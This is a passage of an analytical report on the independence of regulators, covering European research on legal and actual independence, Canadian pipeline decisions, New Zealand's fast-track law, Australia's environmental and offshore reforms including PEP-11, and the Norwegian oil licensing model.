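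He also found some support for the theory that governments protect regulators because they fear losing office. Formal independence was higher in countries where power often passed between parties with different aims. It was slightly lower where power changed hands most often, perhaps because a party that expects to return soon would be limiting its own future control. But when Hanretty and Koop rescored Gilardi's data with their own measure, this drop disappeared, and more frequent changes of government went with more independence. Both analyses use each country's average over four decades, so they cannot show what a government expected when it wrote a particular law. A separate study by Gilardi, which measured the risk of losing office year by year, reached similar conclusions about when governments set up agencies.

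Legal protection was weaker in countries with many "veto players", meaning parties or institutions that must agree before policy can change. Gilardi argues this is because policy in these countries is already hard to reverse, so investors have less need of an independent regulator.

### Does legal protection work?

Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, tested whether legal protection affects what happens in practice. They traced the careers of 321 chief executives at 87 agencies in 17 Western European countries and calculated two figures for each agency. Turnover, T, is 1 divided by the average number of years that a chief executive stays. Vulnerability, V, is the share of changes of government that a change of chief executive followed within six months. They put both on a common scale, so that each had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and combined them:

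actual independence = 1 − (T + V)/2

The average agency therefore scores 1. An agency whose chief executives stayed five years on average, and which got a new chief executive after one in five changes of government, would score about 0.57.

Agencies with more formal independence had more actual independence, but the effect was modest. An increase of one standard deviation in the legal score (0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1) raised actual independence by about 0.2, or a quarter of its standard deviation. For an average agency, the coefficients imply that a chief executive would stay for about 5.9 years instead of 5.3, and that 5 per cent of changes of government would bring in a new one, down from 9 per cent. The rule of law had the largest effect. An increase of one standard deviation, roughly the gap between Spain and the United Kingdom, raised actual independence by about half a point. Hanretty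 and Koop calculate that, to make its financial markets regulator as independent as Germany's, Greece would have to become as law-abiding as Norway and give the regulator the third-highest legal score in the sample.

The result is also fragile. The simple correlation between formal and actual independence was only 0.03, and the link appeared only when Hanretty and Koop controlled for the rule of law and veto players. One likely reason is that countries with many veto players give regulators less legal protection but more independence in practice, because no single party can easily punish a regulator. When Hanretty and Koop counted departures within nine or twelve months of a change of government instead of six, the effect of the law fell just short of significance even at the loosest conventional threshold. The analysis is correlational, so the laws themselves may have less effect than the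 figures suggest. A government that respects regulators may both write protective laws and leave agency heads alone.

Turnover is a crude proxy for independence, since a chief executive may keep the job for years by never annoying a minister. Hanretty and Koop checked for this by looking at the 26 chief executives who had served for at least 12 years. Eighteen of them worked at agencies where no change of government had brought a new chief executive, and the careers of the others did not suggest subservience. The longest-serving, Valfrid Paulsson of Sweden's environmental agency, successfully opposed a government plan to dam a river. These findings are reassuring about the longest careers but are weaker evidence about officials who quietly serve one five-year term.

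Maggetti (2007), in *De facto independence after delegation*, studied 16 Western European regulators using a different method, fuzzy-set analysis, in which the researcher scores each case between 0 and 1 for how fully it belongs to a set, such as "independent in law" or "independent in practice". Legal independence would be sufficient for actual independence if almost no regulator scored lower in practice than in law, and necessary if almost none scored higher. Maggetti found that it was neither sufficient nor necessary. According to Hanretty and Koop, an agency's age, its membership of European networks of regulators and the number of veto players in the country mattered more.

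These findings are compatible, because a modest average effect leaves room for many regulators that have little independence in practice despite strong laws, and for others that are independent in practice without such laws. Even in Maggetti's sample of 16 cases, legal and actual independence were positively correlated, at 0.23 on Gilardi's scale and 0.34 on Hanretty and Koop's, though neither correlation is statistically significant in so small a sample.

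Some evidence suggests that legal independence also improves a regulator's work. *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* (2016) compared competition authorities in 30 OECD countries and found that those with more formal independence did better work, while formal accountability to politicians did not improve quality. But competition authorities mostly apply economic tests to mergers and cartels, so the finding may not extend to a regulator that has to weigh jobs against protecting a river.

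Almost all of these studies cover countries with reliable courts and established parties. Hanretty and Koop cite research that found regulators in Latin America less independent than those in Western Europe on similar measures of turnover, as their own result on the rule of law would predict. In the Western Balkans and on the European Union's eastern borders, the OECD found that special laws for individual agencies usually bypass the general laws on public administration, and that in the worst cases politicians use agencies as a source of spoils. A high score for legal independence there may reflect weak oversight more than a commitment to expert regulation.

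### Political salience

If ministers want control over whatever voters care about, regulators in salient fields should be less independent in practice. Hanretty and Koop estimated the effect of salience at almost exactly zero. But they measured salience by the importance of the ministry each agency was linked to, so a dispute over a copper mine and a routine check on a sewage works would be equally salient if the same ministry were responsible for both.

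Other studies suggest that political salience does matter. Egeberg and Trondal used surveys of Norwegian officials and found that those in agencies paid less attention to political signals than those in ministries. As Hanretty and Koop report, the political salience of the issue and officials' discretion in their tasks also made a difference. Christel Koop's 2011 study of Dutch independent agencies found that those dealing with more salient issues had more legal obligations to answer to politicians.

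The null result may also arise because ministers act earlier than these measures can detect. Ministers who have already kept the most contentious decisions for themselves, or attached strict reporting duties to them, have less reason to remove the head of the agency later. A sample of agency heads would then show little effect of salience, even if salience had largely determined what their agencies were allowed to decide.

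### Party ties

Ministers can also influence an agency by choosing who runs it. Ennser-Jedenastik (2016), in *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, examined about 700 top appointments at more than 100 regulators in 16 Western European countries between 1996 and 2013. He found that people with ties to a governing party were much more likely to get the job at agencies with more formal independence. One might expect a strong law to discourage political appointments instead, either because it takes the choice away from a single minister or because a government would not want to damage the regulator's credibility.

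His explanation reverses the policy-conflict theory. A minister who has lost the power to give an agency orders has more reason to put an ally in charge. If the law gives Eskmoor's Mines Authority exclusive competence and its chair a secure seven-year term, choosing the chair may be the minister's last chance to influence the mine. Another possibility is that independent agencies attract less public attention than ministries, or that they are easier places to find jobs for party members where the civil service is closed to outsiders. Against the jobs explanation, Ennser-Jedenastik cites a comparison of 15 European democracies which found that parties now use such appointments mainly to control institutions, and less to reward loyalty.

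This finding makes the evidence on turnover harder to interpret. A party loyalist who serves a full term and survives a change of government counts as a sign of independence in Hanretty and Koop's data, but as a sign of politicisation in Ennser-Jedenastik's. Both interpretations could be right. Earlier work by Ennser-Jedenastik found that strong legal protection helped agency heads with ties to opposition parties stay in office, while at weakly protected agencies such ties were likely to shorten their careers. So the law seems to make agency heads harder to remove, and that makes the original appointment more valuable.

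A party tie does not prove that an appointee will do what the party wants, and some of the 700 may have been excellent regulators who happened to belong to a party. Ennser-Jedenastik notes in *Political Appointments and Regulatory Outcomes* that there is hardly any systematic research on how partisan appointments affect policy, except at central banks and high courts.

### Taking powers back

A government that dislikes what a regulator does can also change the law. Rangoni and Thatcher (2022), in *National De-delegation in Multi-Level Settings*, looked for attempts by politicians in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain to take powers back from telecommunications and electricity regulators between 2000 and 2020. They searched legislation and newspapers, interviewed senior officials, and found attempts in all five countries.

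Rising prices prompted many of the cases in electricity. After 2008 household prices rose by an average of 33 per cent, often for reasons outside the regulators' control, such as world energy prices and subsidies for renewable power. Consumers blamed governments anyway. The Spanish government took back the power to set network charges, and in 2018 the British government introduced a temporary cap on the bills of 11 million customers.

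But prices cannot be the whole explanation, because governments also took powers back in telecommunications, where prices fell over the same period. There they were often protecting large national companies. Immediately after Spain's telecommunications regulator heavily fined Telefónica, the government limited the fines it could impose. In return for investment in broadband, Germany's government exempted Deutsche Telekom, in which the state still had a large stake, from duties to give rivals access to its network, and the regulator had no say in the decision.

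Most of these attempts did not last. Governments merged several regulators but abolished none outright. Some measures were temporary by design, governments dropped other plans, and Italy's government reversed one within weeks. Over the two decades, the regulators gained powers overall. Rangoni and Thatcher attribute much of this to European Union law. The European Commission threatened or took legal action against governments that weakened their regulators, and new EU legislation gave regulators more powers and more protection. Britain was an exception because it rarely took powers back from its regulators and often gave them more before EU law required it to.

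The electricity cases count against the blame-shifting theory. Governments had delegated electricity prices but were still held responsible for them, and they reacted by taking control. The Spanish and German telecommunications cases fit the coalition-building account better, since ministers intervened to help well-organised companies. They also show governments going back on their commitments in industries with heavy sunk investment, where credible commitment should matter most. The restraint on these governments came largely from outside the country, and a regulator in Canada or Australia has no equivalent of the European Commission to defend it.

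The study ends before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 raised energy prices much further. Rangoni and Thatcher note that many governments then capped prices and paid enormous subsidies, and that some nationalised suppliers. Researchers have since begun to study how regulators fare under populist governments, but they still know more about pressure on ministries and the civil service than on regulators.

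### Terms, dismissal, appointment and funding

These studies offer some guidance on how to write an enabling law, but they support a package of protections better than any single clause. Hanretty and Koop relate actual independence to the overall score for legal independence, so their results do not show what a longer term or a separate budget would achieve alone. Their examples of how governments part with agency heads are more useful for judging individual clauses.

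Dismissals were rare, because most chief executives who had lost a government's support resigned first. By far the largest group of political departures was people the government chose not to reappoint. In Portugal, the government did not renew the term of Abel Mateus, the chairman of the competition authority, after he quarrelled with ministers over his action against former state-owned utilities. Non-renewable terms would remove this threat, and if they also ran across elections, fewer would end just as a new government took office. Protection from dismissal deals with a less common problem, but it is still worth including, within whatever limits the constitution sets, and the survival of agency heads with opposition ties suggests that it works.

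The case for moving appointments from ministers to parliament is weaker. Hanretty and Koop point out that this changes little if the cabinet controls parliament, and that a board may become extremely partisan if each party can choose some of its members. Ennser-Jedenastik's results suggest that the choice of appointee matters more as terms become more secure. The law could exclude candidates who have recently held party office, although a government could still find a sympathetic candidate who is not a party member.

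The statistical evidence is weakest on funding. Hanretty and Koop's measure gives a weight of 1.52 to a ban on the head holding other public posts and 1.35 to a limit on reappointing board members, but only 0.13 to the source of an agency's money and 0.16 to control of its budget. These weights show how well a rule indicates that the rest of the law is protective, so ministers could still use budgets to apply pressure despite the low figures. Steen Gade, the head of Denmark's environment agency, resigned two years after a centre-right government took office, believing that it wanted to starve environmental work of funds. Industry fees would help in such a case only if ministers could not cap them or cut the agency's other income to match.

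## Pipelines, mines and offshore gas: what changed when the final decision moved

Independence scores barely reflect decisions that the law never gave to the regulator. The importance of these decisions is easier to see where a legislature has changed who makes them, or where a minister and a regulator decide different questions about the same project. Canada, New Zealand and Australia have provided several examples since 2012. None isolates the effect of changing who decides, because governments usually also change the deadlines, the hearings or the tests that a project must pass.

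### Canadian pipelines before and after 2012

From 1959 a large Canadian pipeline needed the consent of both the National Energy Board and the cabinet, and either could stop it. The original law did not let the government give the board even general policy directions, as Cleland, Thomson and Gattinger (2020) note in *Policymakers, Regulators and Courts*. The board could also block power lines that crossed the border. In 2004 it refused one that an American company, Sumas Energy 2, wanted to build to connect a planned gas-fired power station just south of the border to the grid in British Columbia. The board refused because it found that the station would pollute the air of a Canadian valley and bring Canada few benefits. The company challenged the refusal in court and lost.

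In 2012 parliament passed a budget law, the Jobs, Growth and Long-term Prosperity Act, which turned the board's decisions on large pipelines into recommendations. The board still held hearings, then wrote a report that recommended for or against the pipeline and listed the conditions that should apply if it went ahead. The cabinet then ordered the board to issue a certificate or dismiss the application. Since the cabinet could already block a pipeline that the board supported, its new power was to approve one that the board opposed.

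The same law also replaced the statute on environmental assessment, gave the board 15 months to review a large pipeline, and narrowed the right to take part in hearings. The natural resources minister, Joe Oliver, had complained in an open letter that January about "environmental and other radical groups" that wanted to block major projects. The government wanted quicker approvals, and moving the final decision was one of several ways to get them.

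The first big test was Northern Gateway, Enbridge's plan to build twin pipelines between Alberta and the port of Kitimat in British Columbia. A review panel recommended the project in December 2013, subject to 209 conditions, and Stephen Harper's Conservative cabinet approved it in June 2014. Two years later the Federal Court of Appeal quashed the approval because the government had not properly consulted First Nations after the panel reported. By then the Liberals were in office under Justin Trudeau, who had opposed the pipeline. His cabinet could have repeated the consultation and decided again, but it rejected the project in November 2016.

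On the day it announced that rejection, the cabinet approved the expansion of Trans Mountain, an existing pipeline from Edmonton to the Vancouver area. The board had recommended the expansion, subject to 157 conditions. British Columbia's government opposed it, and in April 2018 the owner, Kinder Morgan, suspended most of its spending on the project. In May the federal government agreed to buy the pipeline for C$4.5 billion. On 30 August 2018, a day before the sale closed, the Federal Court of Appeal quashed this approval too. It found that the board had wrongly left tanker traffic out of its definition of the project, and that the government had again failed to consult First Nations properly. After a second review the board still supported the project, and the cabinet reapproved it in June 2019. The court dismissed the next challenge in 2020, and the expanded pipeline opened in May 2024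 at a cost of about C$34 billion.

Neither pipeline's outcome depended on the 2012 amendments. The expert bodies recommended both projects, so the cabinet never used its new power to approve a project against their advice. Under the 1959 law, ministers would have faced much the same choice. The amendments may have had subtler effects. Commissioners who know that a refusal is only advice may write their reports differently, and opponents who see ministers as the real judges have less reason to put their case at a hearing. Two pipelines are too few to show whether the amendments had either effect.

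One of the OECD's reasons for independence is that a state with a stake in the market is a poor judge of its own case, and Trans Mountain illustrates this. In June 2019 the cabinet was deciding whether to approve the expansion of a pipeline the government owned. If the law had still allowed the board to refuse the expansion, a body without that financial interest could have stopped it.

Parliament left this arrangement in place when it replaced the board with the Canada Energy Regulator in August 2019. The new law separated the directors who run the organisation from the commissioners who hear cases, but the cabinet kept the final decision on large pipelines. According to the regulator's briefing for ministers, *The CER and the Minister of Energy and Natural Resources*, the minister takes the regulator's project recommendations to the cabinet, proposes the commissioners, directors and chief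 executive for appointment, and recommends the budget. The minister may also give directions on matters of general application and, in certain cases, on how long a review should take. The briefing describes the commission as a court of record with "adjudicative independence when making recommendations and decisions". For large pipelines, that independence covers only a recommendation, which ministers can reject.

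### Deciding the policy first

All these laws put the political decision at the end, after the company has paid for years of engineering and hearings. In 2017 an expert panel that the Canadian government had appointed to review the National Energy Board proposed putting it first. The cabinet would decide within a year whether a major project was in the national interest. If it was, the regulator would hold detailed hearings and make the final decision.

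Under this policy-first design, Eskmoor Copper would first ask the minister whether the country wanted a copper mine at the head of that valley. If the minister said no, the company would lose a few months and the cost of an outline plan. If the minister said yes, the Mines Authority would no longer have to hear arguments about whether copper matters more than farming. It would decide whether this pit could operate safely, and it could still refuse. The design resembles the Economic Council of Canada's advice that ministers should set policy in advance instead of reviewing decisions afterwards, except that the minister would rule on individual projects.

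A policy-first law makes promises more credible by making them harder for voters to undo. If Canada had had such a law when Enbridge applied to build Northern Gateway in 2010, the Conservatives would almost certainly have declared the pipeline to be in the national interest, and the panel's approval in December 2013 would have been final. The Liberals could then have stopped the project only by changing the law or paying compensation. Enbridge would have had a firmer promise, but the many people who voted for a party that opposed the pipeline would have found that the previous government had settled the question years earlier.

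The design would probably not have prevented the court defeats. The duty to consult First Nations applies whenever the government considers a step that could harm their rights, so officials would have had to consult before the cabinet's early decision as well as during the hearings. In Trans Mountain, the board made one of the errors, and it could have done so whatever the order of decisions. An earlier political decision might at least have exposed the conflict with British Columbia before Kinder Morgan committed so much money.

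Ministers would also be deciding when they know least. At the start, nobody has surveyed the river crossings or modelled a spill, so the cabinet would be weighing jobs against a risk it could not yet measure. In the simple model of delegation as a trade-off between expertise and control, this means ministers lose more by deciding without the regulator. This ignorance matters less if the regulator can later reject the project, because an unexpected serious problem found in the hearings would still stop it. Even then, commissioners may find it hard to refuse a pipeline that the prime minister has already declared in the national interest.

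Canada adopted the first half of this design in 2025 without the second. The Building Canada Act, which became law that June, lets the cabinet list projects it considers to be in the national interest. Once a project is listed, the Act treats the findings required by other federal laws as already made in the project's favour. A minister then issues a single document that sets the conditions and replaces the separate permits. The government must consult Indigenous peoples whose rights the project may affect, and the Act contains extra safety provisions for nuclear and energy projects. Otherwise, regulators advise on how to build a project the cabinet has already approved.

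This gives a company more certainty than the 2017 proposal would have, but it removes that proposal's main safeguard for the public, a regulator that could still refuse a project after seeing the evidence. If detailed studies showed that a listed project would seriously harm a river, the decision to stop the project would lie mainly with the ministers who had publicly endorsed it. The power to add projects to the list lasts only five years, which suggests that parliament saw the law more as a response to exceptional circumstances (the country was then in a trade dispute with the United States) than as a lasting way to divide decisions.

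### New Zealand's ministers give up the last word

New Zealand came closer to the full design, though partly by accident. In 2020 a Labour government created a fast track for building projects during the pandemic, in which ministers chose the projects and expert panels decided whether to approve them. In March 2024 a new National-led government introduced a broader Fast-track Approvals Bill. It covered several kinds of permission, including some under conservation and wildlife law, and it gave three ministers the final decision, while the panels would only make recommendations.

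About 27,000 people and organisations made submissions on the bill. Many objected that it gave three politicians too much power, and the Auditor-General warned about conflicts of interest. In August 2024 the infrastructure minister, Chris Bishop, announced that the panels would make the final decisions after all, as they had under Labour's law. Parliament passed the amended bill that December.

This is weaker evidence than it looks for the blame-shifting theory, which predicts that ministers will give powers away after a controversy. Ministers gave up the final decision on each project but kept control over which projects could use the fast track. The Act itself listed 149 projects, and ministers can refer others. A referral is the reverse of a call-in, because the minister picks a named project and hands the decision to somebody else. The Act also made approval more likely by limiting the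 panels' freedom to refuse. Broadly, a panel that wants to refuse a project because of its harmful effects must find that those effects are out of proportion to the project's regional or national benefits.

Ministers regained some influence in December 2025, when parliament amended the Act. The government can now publish policy statements on the regional or national benefits of particular kinds of project, and panels must take these into account. Such statements are public and general, so they are easier to defend than an instruction to approve a particular mine. They also directly affect the panels' main judgment. If the government tells panels to regard new mines as highly beneficial, a panel will need to find much more harm to refuse one.

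The table compares the main Canadian and New Zealand arrangements.

| Arrangement | First step | Final decision | Can ministers approve a project that the expert body opposes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 1959 law | Board decides | Cabinet, if the board approves | No |
| Canada, 2012 and 2019 laws | Regulator recommends | Cabinet | Yes |
| Canadian expert panel's proposal, 2017 | Cabinet decides whether the project is in the national interest | Regulator | No |
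| Building Canada Act, 2025 | Cabinet lists the project | Minister, who sets the conditions | Generally yes, subject to the extra safety provisions |
| New Zealand bill, as introduced in 2024 | Ministers refer the project, then a panel recommends | Ministers | Yes |
| New Zealand Act, 2024 | Ministers refer the project, or parliament lists it | Expert panel | No |

### How Australia's environmental agency lost the approval decision

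In Australia, the important move took place before the law passed. Major projects that threaten nationally protected species or places need the environment minister's approval under the Environment Protection and Biodiversity Conservation Act 1999 (EPBC Act). Graeme Samuel, a former head of the competition authority, reviewed the Act and concluded in 2020 that it was out of date and did not protect the environment. He proposed binding national standards and an independent commissioner to audit decisions, but not a new agency to make them.

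The Labor government that came to power in 2022 went further, committing to an independent agency that would both assess development proposals and decide on them, according to a Senate committee's report on the later bill (Parliament of Australia, *Chapter 3*). In August 2023, the animal protection charity HSI Australia (2023) still expected the agency to replace the minister as "the key decision maker".

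By the time the government introduced its bills in May 2024, the plan had changed. The agency would enforce the law and issue various permits, but it would decide on major projects only if the minister delegated that power to it. The government withdrew even this version in February 2025. The Parliamentary Library's *Environment Protection Reform Bill 2025*, a digest for members of parliament, recounts that the environment minister, Tanya Plibersek, reportedly negotiated a deal with the Greens and an independent senator in November 2024, but that the prime minister reportedly intervened amid industry lobbying and an approaching election.

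One month later, the government gave up a ministerial power in order to protect an industry. Environmental groups had asked the minister to reconsider an old decision that allowed salmon farming in Macquarie Harbour in Tasmania, home to an endangered fish, the Maugean skate. Whatever the minister decided would have angered either fish farmers or conservationists. According to the Parliamentary Library, a bill removed the minister's ability to reverse such decisions in certain circumstances if the activity had begun more than five years before the request. It passed both houses the day after its introduction. The episode fits the blame-shifting theory, although the government arranged for nobody to make the decision instead of passing it to an expert.

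After winning the election, Labour introduced a new package of seven bills in October 2025, and parliament passed them within a month. The National Environmental Protection Agency began work on 1 July 2026. Its chief executive formally holds its powers, which fall into two groups. The minister has far more control over one group than the other.

The chief executive holds the first group of powers directly. The *Environment Protection Reform Act 2025* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025) creates many of them by replacing "Minister" with "CEO" in earlier statutes. The chief executive now decides on permits for activities that affect protected species in areas under federal control, and on permits to dump waste at sea or export hazardous waste. The chief executive can also order environmental audits and ask the Federal Court to stop an unlawful activity or impose a penalty. *Environmental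 law reforms*, by the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth, also lists two new powers, to issue environment protection orders and to make rulings, which set out the chief executive's opinion on how the law applies.

Approvals for major projects belong to the second group. Section 515AAA of the EPBC Act, which the 2025 law added, allows the minister to delegate "all or any" of the minister's powers to the chief executive or senior staff, except some that the Act bars the minister from delegating. Under the same section, a delegate is "subject to the directions of the delegator". Another law firm, Allens, says in *Federal environmental reform* that the chief executive is not subject to direction by the minister. That is a fair description of the first group of powers but not of the second.

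Suppose Eskmoor's pit were in Australia and threatened a protected frog. The minister could decide the application personally, or delegate it to the department or the agency. If the minister chose the agency, its chief executive could be left to decide freely or directed to approve the mine. Australia's general rules on delegation would also let the minister make the decision personally after delegating it, so the minister could call it in even without a call-in clause. A new section of the Act requires the minister to keep a public register of delegations, but does not require the register to include directions. The public would therefore know that the agency had the power to decide on the mine, but might not know that the minister had directed the chief executive to approve it.

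On its website, the agency, which calls itself the National EPA, describes its "independence model" as a mix of decisions that the minister delegates and decisions that belong to the chief executive, with independent enforcement as a core feature.

Alesina and Tabellini's coalition-building model and the public-interest account both predict this division, in which the minister keeps approvals and the agency gets inspections and penalties. They differ over technical or uncontroversial approvals. A minister concerned only about value judgments should be happy to delegate these approvals without directing the result.

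### The national interest approval and the argument over independence

The 2025 reforms also restrict the minister. For these approvals, the minister must be satisfied that a project will not have an "unacceptable impact" on protected species or places, is consistent with the relevant national environmental standards, and will more than make up for any significant damage that remains (the Act's net gain test). Parliament seems to have tightened the second condition, since approvals only had to be "not inconsistent" with the standards according to the Parliamentary Library's digest of the original bill. The minister still has room for judgment, because the legal question is whether the minister is satisfied that a project meets these conditions, not directly whether it does.

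A national interest approval is an exception to these limits. According to the Parliamentary Library, the bill as introduced would let the minister use it to approve a project that had unacceptable impacts, was inconsistent with the standards and failed the net gain test. The minister could start this process without a request from the company. A separate national interest exemption goes further, releasing a project from the need for environmental approval or assessment. Samuel had accepted that ministers might sometimes need to depart from national standards, but he wanted this to be rare, with published reasons.

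There is a democratic case for such a power, because a minister who invokes the national interest openly admits that the project fails the ordinary tests instead of stretching them until it passes. The danger is that courts and experts cannot easily check the decision, because "national interest" has no technical meaning. How often ministers use the power, and for whom, will be better evidence of why they wanted it than its wording.

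At the agency's launch, the environment minister, Murray Watt, said in *New era for Australia's environment* (2026) that the reforms would strengthen environmental protection and speed up critical housing, energy and minerals projects. He had earlier cited departmental estimates that faster approvals would save the economy between A$500 million and A$7 billion.

Industry's response was mixed but fairly warm. The Australian Industry Group called the reform "a decent balance and a strong improvement", while the Business Council wanted changes. The opposition Coalition of Liberals and Nationals had earlier criticised the idea of an agency as an "added layer of bureaucracy". Its environment spokeswoman, Angie Bell, wanted the minister to be able to give the chief executive binding directions and dismiss them, according to the Parliamentary Library.

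Environmental groups wanted the chief executive to be more independent of the minister. The Environmental Defenders Office, a public-interest legal group, argued in a briefing on the earlier bill (EDO, 2024) that an independent board should appoint the chief executive, as boards do at similar agencies in Australian states. Sophie Scamps, an independent member of parliament, proposed such a board in 2025. In *Ensuring the CEO of the EPA is independently appointed*, she said that the agency would not be truly independent if the minister of the day chose its head. These arguments matter for enforcement but much less for major projects, because even a board-appointed chief executive would have to follow the minister's directions when deciding as a delegate.

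Some criticism was more about what the law exempted than about who applied it. In *Long awaited EPBC reforms fall short of fixing a failing act* (2025), the same lawyers objected that the bills kept exemptions for land clearing and the logging of native forests. The Greens' environment spokeswoman, Sarah Hanson-Young, said the bill served the mining industry. Parliament later narrowed the exemption for continuing land uses, restricting it where the vegetation to be cleared has been growing for at least 15 years.

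The agency's first months offer little evidence about contested approvals. On 19 August 2026 the minister made the first four national standards, which cover protected species and places, compensation for environmental damage, consultation with communities, and data. They will not apply to project decisions until the new approval tests begin, on or before 1 December 2026, according to the National EPA's *Next tranche of environment protection reforms and National Environmental Standards* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes in *Tranche two of the EPBC* (2026) that the government still has to settle other details, including how to calculate a net gain. Until the new tests begin, the minister and any delegates are deciding under the old ones, so even a run of refusals or approvals would reveal little about the new system.

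### Offshore gas: NOPSEMA and the PEP-11 permit

Australia's independent offshore regulator already makes the decision that the new agency can make only as a delegate. The National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (NOPSEMA) decides whether a company's plans for safety, wells and the environment are good enough for it to drill. Since 2014, projects that go through NOPSEMA's process have generally not needed separate approval from the environment minister. The 2025 reforms give this arrangement a new legal basis, but the minister must first be satisfied that NOPSEMA's process meets the national standards. So two gas projects with similar effects on wildlife can have different decision-makers, depending on whether the gas is under land or sea.

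Ministers, however, decide who may explore or produce in the first place. A Joint Authority of the federal resources minister and a minister from the neighbouring state generally grants petroleum titles in federal waters. If they disagree, the federal minister has the final say. A specialist office, the National Offshore Petroleum Titles Administrator, advises them.

NOPSEMA has shown that it will approve unpopular projects. In December 2019 it accepted the Norwegian company Equinor's environmental plan for drilling in the Great Australian Bight, despite large protests along the southern coast. A minister with marginal coastal seats would probably not have welcomed the decision, but no minister had to sign it. Equinor abandoned the project two months later for commercial reasons.

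NOPSEMA lost in court despite its independence, just as the Canadian cabinet did despite its political authority. In 2022 Australia's Federal Court set aside the regulator's acceptance of Santos's drilling plan for the Barossa gas field, north of Darwin, because NOPSEMA had not properly satisfied itself that Santos had consulted the Tiwi Islanders. Moving a decision from minister to regulator changes who must make sure that consultation takes place, but the consultation must still meet the legal standard.

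The offshore gas permit PEP-11 covers seabed off Sydney, the Central Coast and Newcastle, where many residents opposed drilling. In early 2020 the main holder, Asset Energy, applied to change the permit's conditions and extend it. The decision belonged to the resources minister, Keith Pitt, and his counterpart in New South Wales. In April 2021 the prime minister, Scott Morrison, had himself secretly appointed to administer Pitt's department as well. He announced in December that the government would refuse the application, and he formally refused it in March 2022, two months before a federal election.

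The public learned of the appointment only that August, along with others that Morrison had secretly arranged during the pandemic. Virginia Bell, a former High Court judge who led an inquiry, found in November 2022 that he had sought this appointment to take the PEP-11 decision himself, and that it was the only one of his five extra appointments whose powers he had used. She also concluded that the secrecy was corrosive to trust in government. In February 2023 the Federal Court quashed the refusal, after the government conceded that a fair observer might think Morrison had made up his mind in advance.

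The application then went back to the Joint Authority under a Labour government. The new resources minister, Madeleine King, stood aside because of her earlier comments on the project, and the industry minister, Ed Husic, took her place. He refused the application in January 2025, after the company had waited five years, which meant that politicians of both main parties had now rejected it. Asset Energy went back to court.

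Morrison's conduct counts against the idea that ministers keep decisions to be accountable for them. He told voters about the refusal but hid the legal step that made him responsible for it. His conduct also does not fit well with the idea that ministers keep decisions to favour industry, because he sided with coastal voters against a company. The simplest explanation is that he wanted to make the decision himself because he expected it to affect the result in seats his party needed, and he was not willing to leave it even to a colleague.

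The courts had little legal basis for judging whether refusing the permit was a good decision. In *Public Duties on the Disposal of Australia's Non-Renewable Resources*, the legal scholar John Chandler argues that ministers and officials who grant petroleum titles have almost no express duties to get good value for the public. They need not estimate how much tax a project will pay, or compare the project with others that might bring greater benefits. Courts can check whether they followed the statute's steps and acted for a proper purpose. Morrison lost on a question of fairness, so a minister who had kept an open mind, or at least said less in public, might have refused the same permit lawfully.

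Chandler also identifies a drawback of dividing decisions between bodies. Separate parts of government deal with licences, the environment and tax, so nobody weighs a project as a whole. Early in 2020, Northern Oil & Gas Australia went into liquidation and could not pay to remove the Northern Endeavour, an oil production vessel in the Timor Sea. The government faced having to cover the cost, estimated at as much as A$200 million. Chandler suggests officials check more carefully whether a company taking over a licence can afford to clean up afterwards.

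The offshore system is in effect a policy-first design, since ministers decide where companies may look for gas and NOPSEMA later decides whether a particular well is acceptable. PEP-11 shows that ministers can end up deciding the political question repeatedly under this design, because a petroleum permit lasts for years and companies often ask to extend it or change its conditions. This problem did not arise with the Canadian proposal. To give investors a firm answer under such a design, the law would have to specify when the first decision is final and on what grounds a minister may reopen it.

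## Oil and gas licensing: case studies of producing countries

The PEP-11 permit off Sydney is one of many oil and gas decisions that ministers have kept for themselves. In most producing countries the state owns the oil underground, so a production licence is partly a permit and partly a sale of public property. The company pays through taxes, royalties or a share of the field. Most research comparing how governments divide this work between ministers, regulators and state oil companies starts with Norway.

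### The Norwegian model

Norway splits the management of its oil between three bodies. A ministry sets policy. Statoil (now Equinor), a state company founded in 1972, explores for and produces oil commercially. A directorate founded the same year collects data, gives technical advice and supervises every oil company, including Statoil. *The Limits of Institutional Design in Oil Sector Governance*, an early paper on whether other countries should copy this model, credits the split with reducing conflicts of interest and letting Statoil concentrate on business.

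In Norway, the directorate assesses the geology and advises on the applicants, but the ministry runs the licensing process and the government awards the licences, so licensing is a reserved decision. The model that advisers recommend to other countries often delegates more than Norway does. Heller and Marcel (2012), in *Institutional Design in Low-Capacity Oil Hotspots*, describe it as one in which an independent body both allocates licences and monitors the companies that win them.

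Thurber, Hults and Heller (2011), in *Exporting the "Norwegian Model"*, compared ten long-established producers, including Norway, Brazil, Nigeria, Angola and Saudi Arabia. Some had separated their policy, regulatory and commercial functions, and others had not. They judged each oil sector by how reliably it generated revenue for the government's short-term and long-term aims. A sector can score well on this measure even if the government wastes the money, and they acknowledged in the earlier paper that they had not examined the effects on development or human welfare.

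Thurber and colleagues concluded that a country can run its oil sector successfully without separating the functions. Separation had worked only in countries with both capable institutions and strong political competition. The table shows their conclusions for different conditions.

| | Strong political competition | Unchallenged leader |
|---|---|---|
| Capable institutions | Separation has worked, as in Norway | One body can often do everything, but a change of leader may upset the arrangement |
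| Weak institutions | The hardest case, as in Nigeria: no single body can control the sector, and separation is difficult to carry out | Better to keep the functions together until institutions improve |

Capable institutions matter because three bodies need three sets of geologists, lawyers and accountants. One likely reason political competition matters is that a party that may soon lose office benefits from a regulator its opponents cannot control, as Moe's theory suggests. An unchallenged leader does not fear losing office and can overrule the regulator anyway.

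The ten cases support the first conclusion, that separation is not essential, better than the second, because a single country that succeeds without separation is enough to establish it. The evidence for the second is thinner, since two conditions and two ways of organising the sector give eight combinations, or about one country for each. Norway also had a competent civil service before it found oil, so its success may owe little to the three-way split. *Norway's Evolving Champion*, a study of Statoil, concludes that the country's success has been about much more than a formula.

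### Countries with few experts

Heller and Marcel studied countries that had to manage oil with very few qualified people. They scored each country from 1 to 5 on the capacity of its administration, workforce and oil institutions, and counted it as low-capacity if it scored 1 or 2 on at least two. They then assessed about a dozen cases for technical and economic performance and for accountability.

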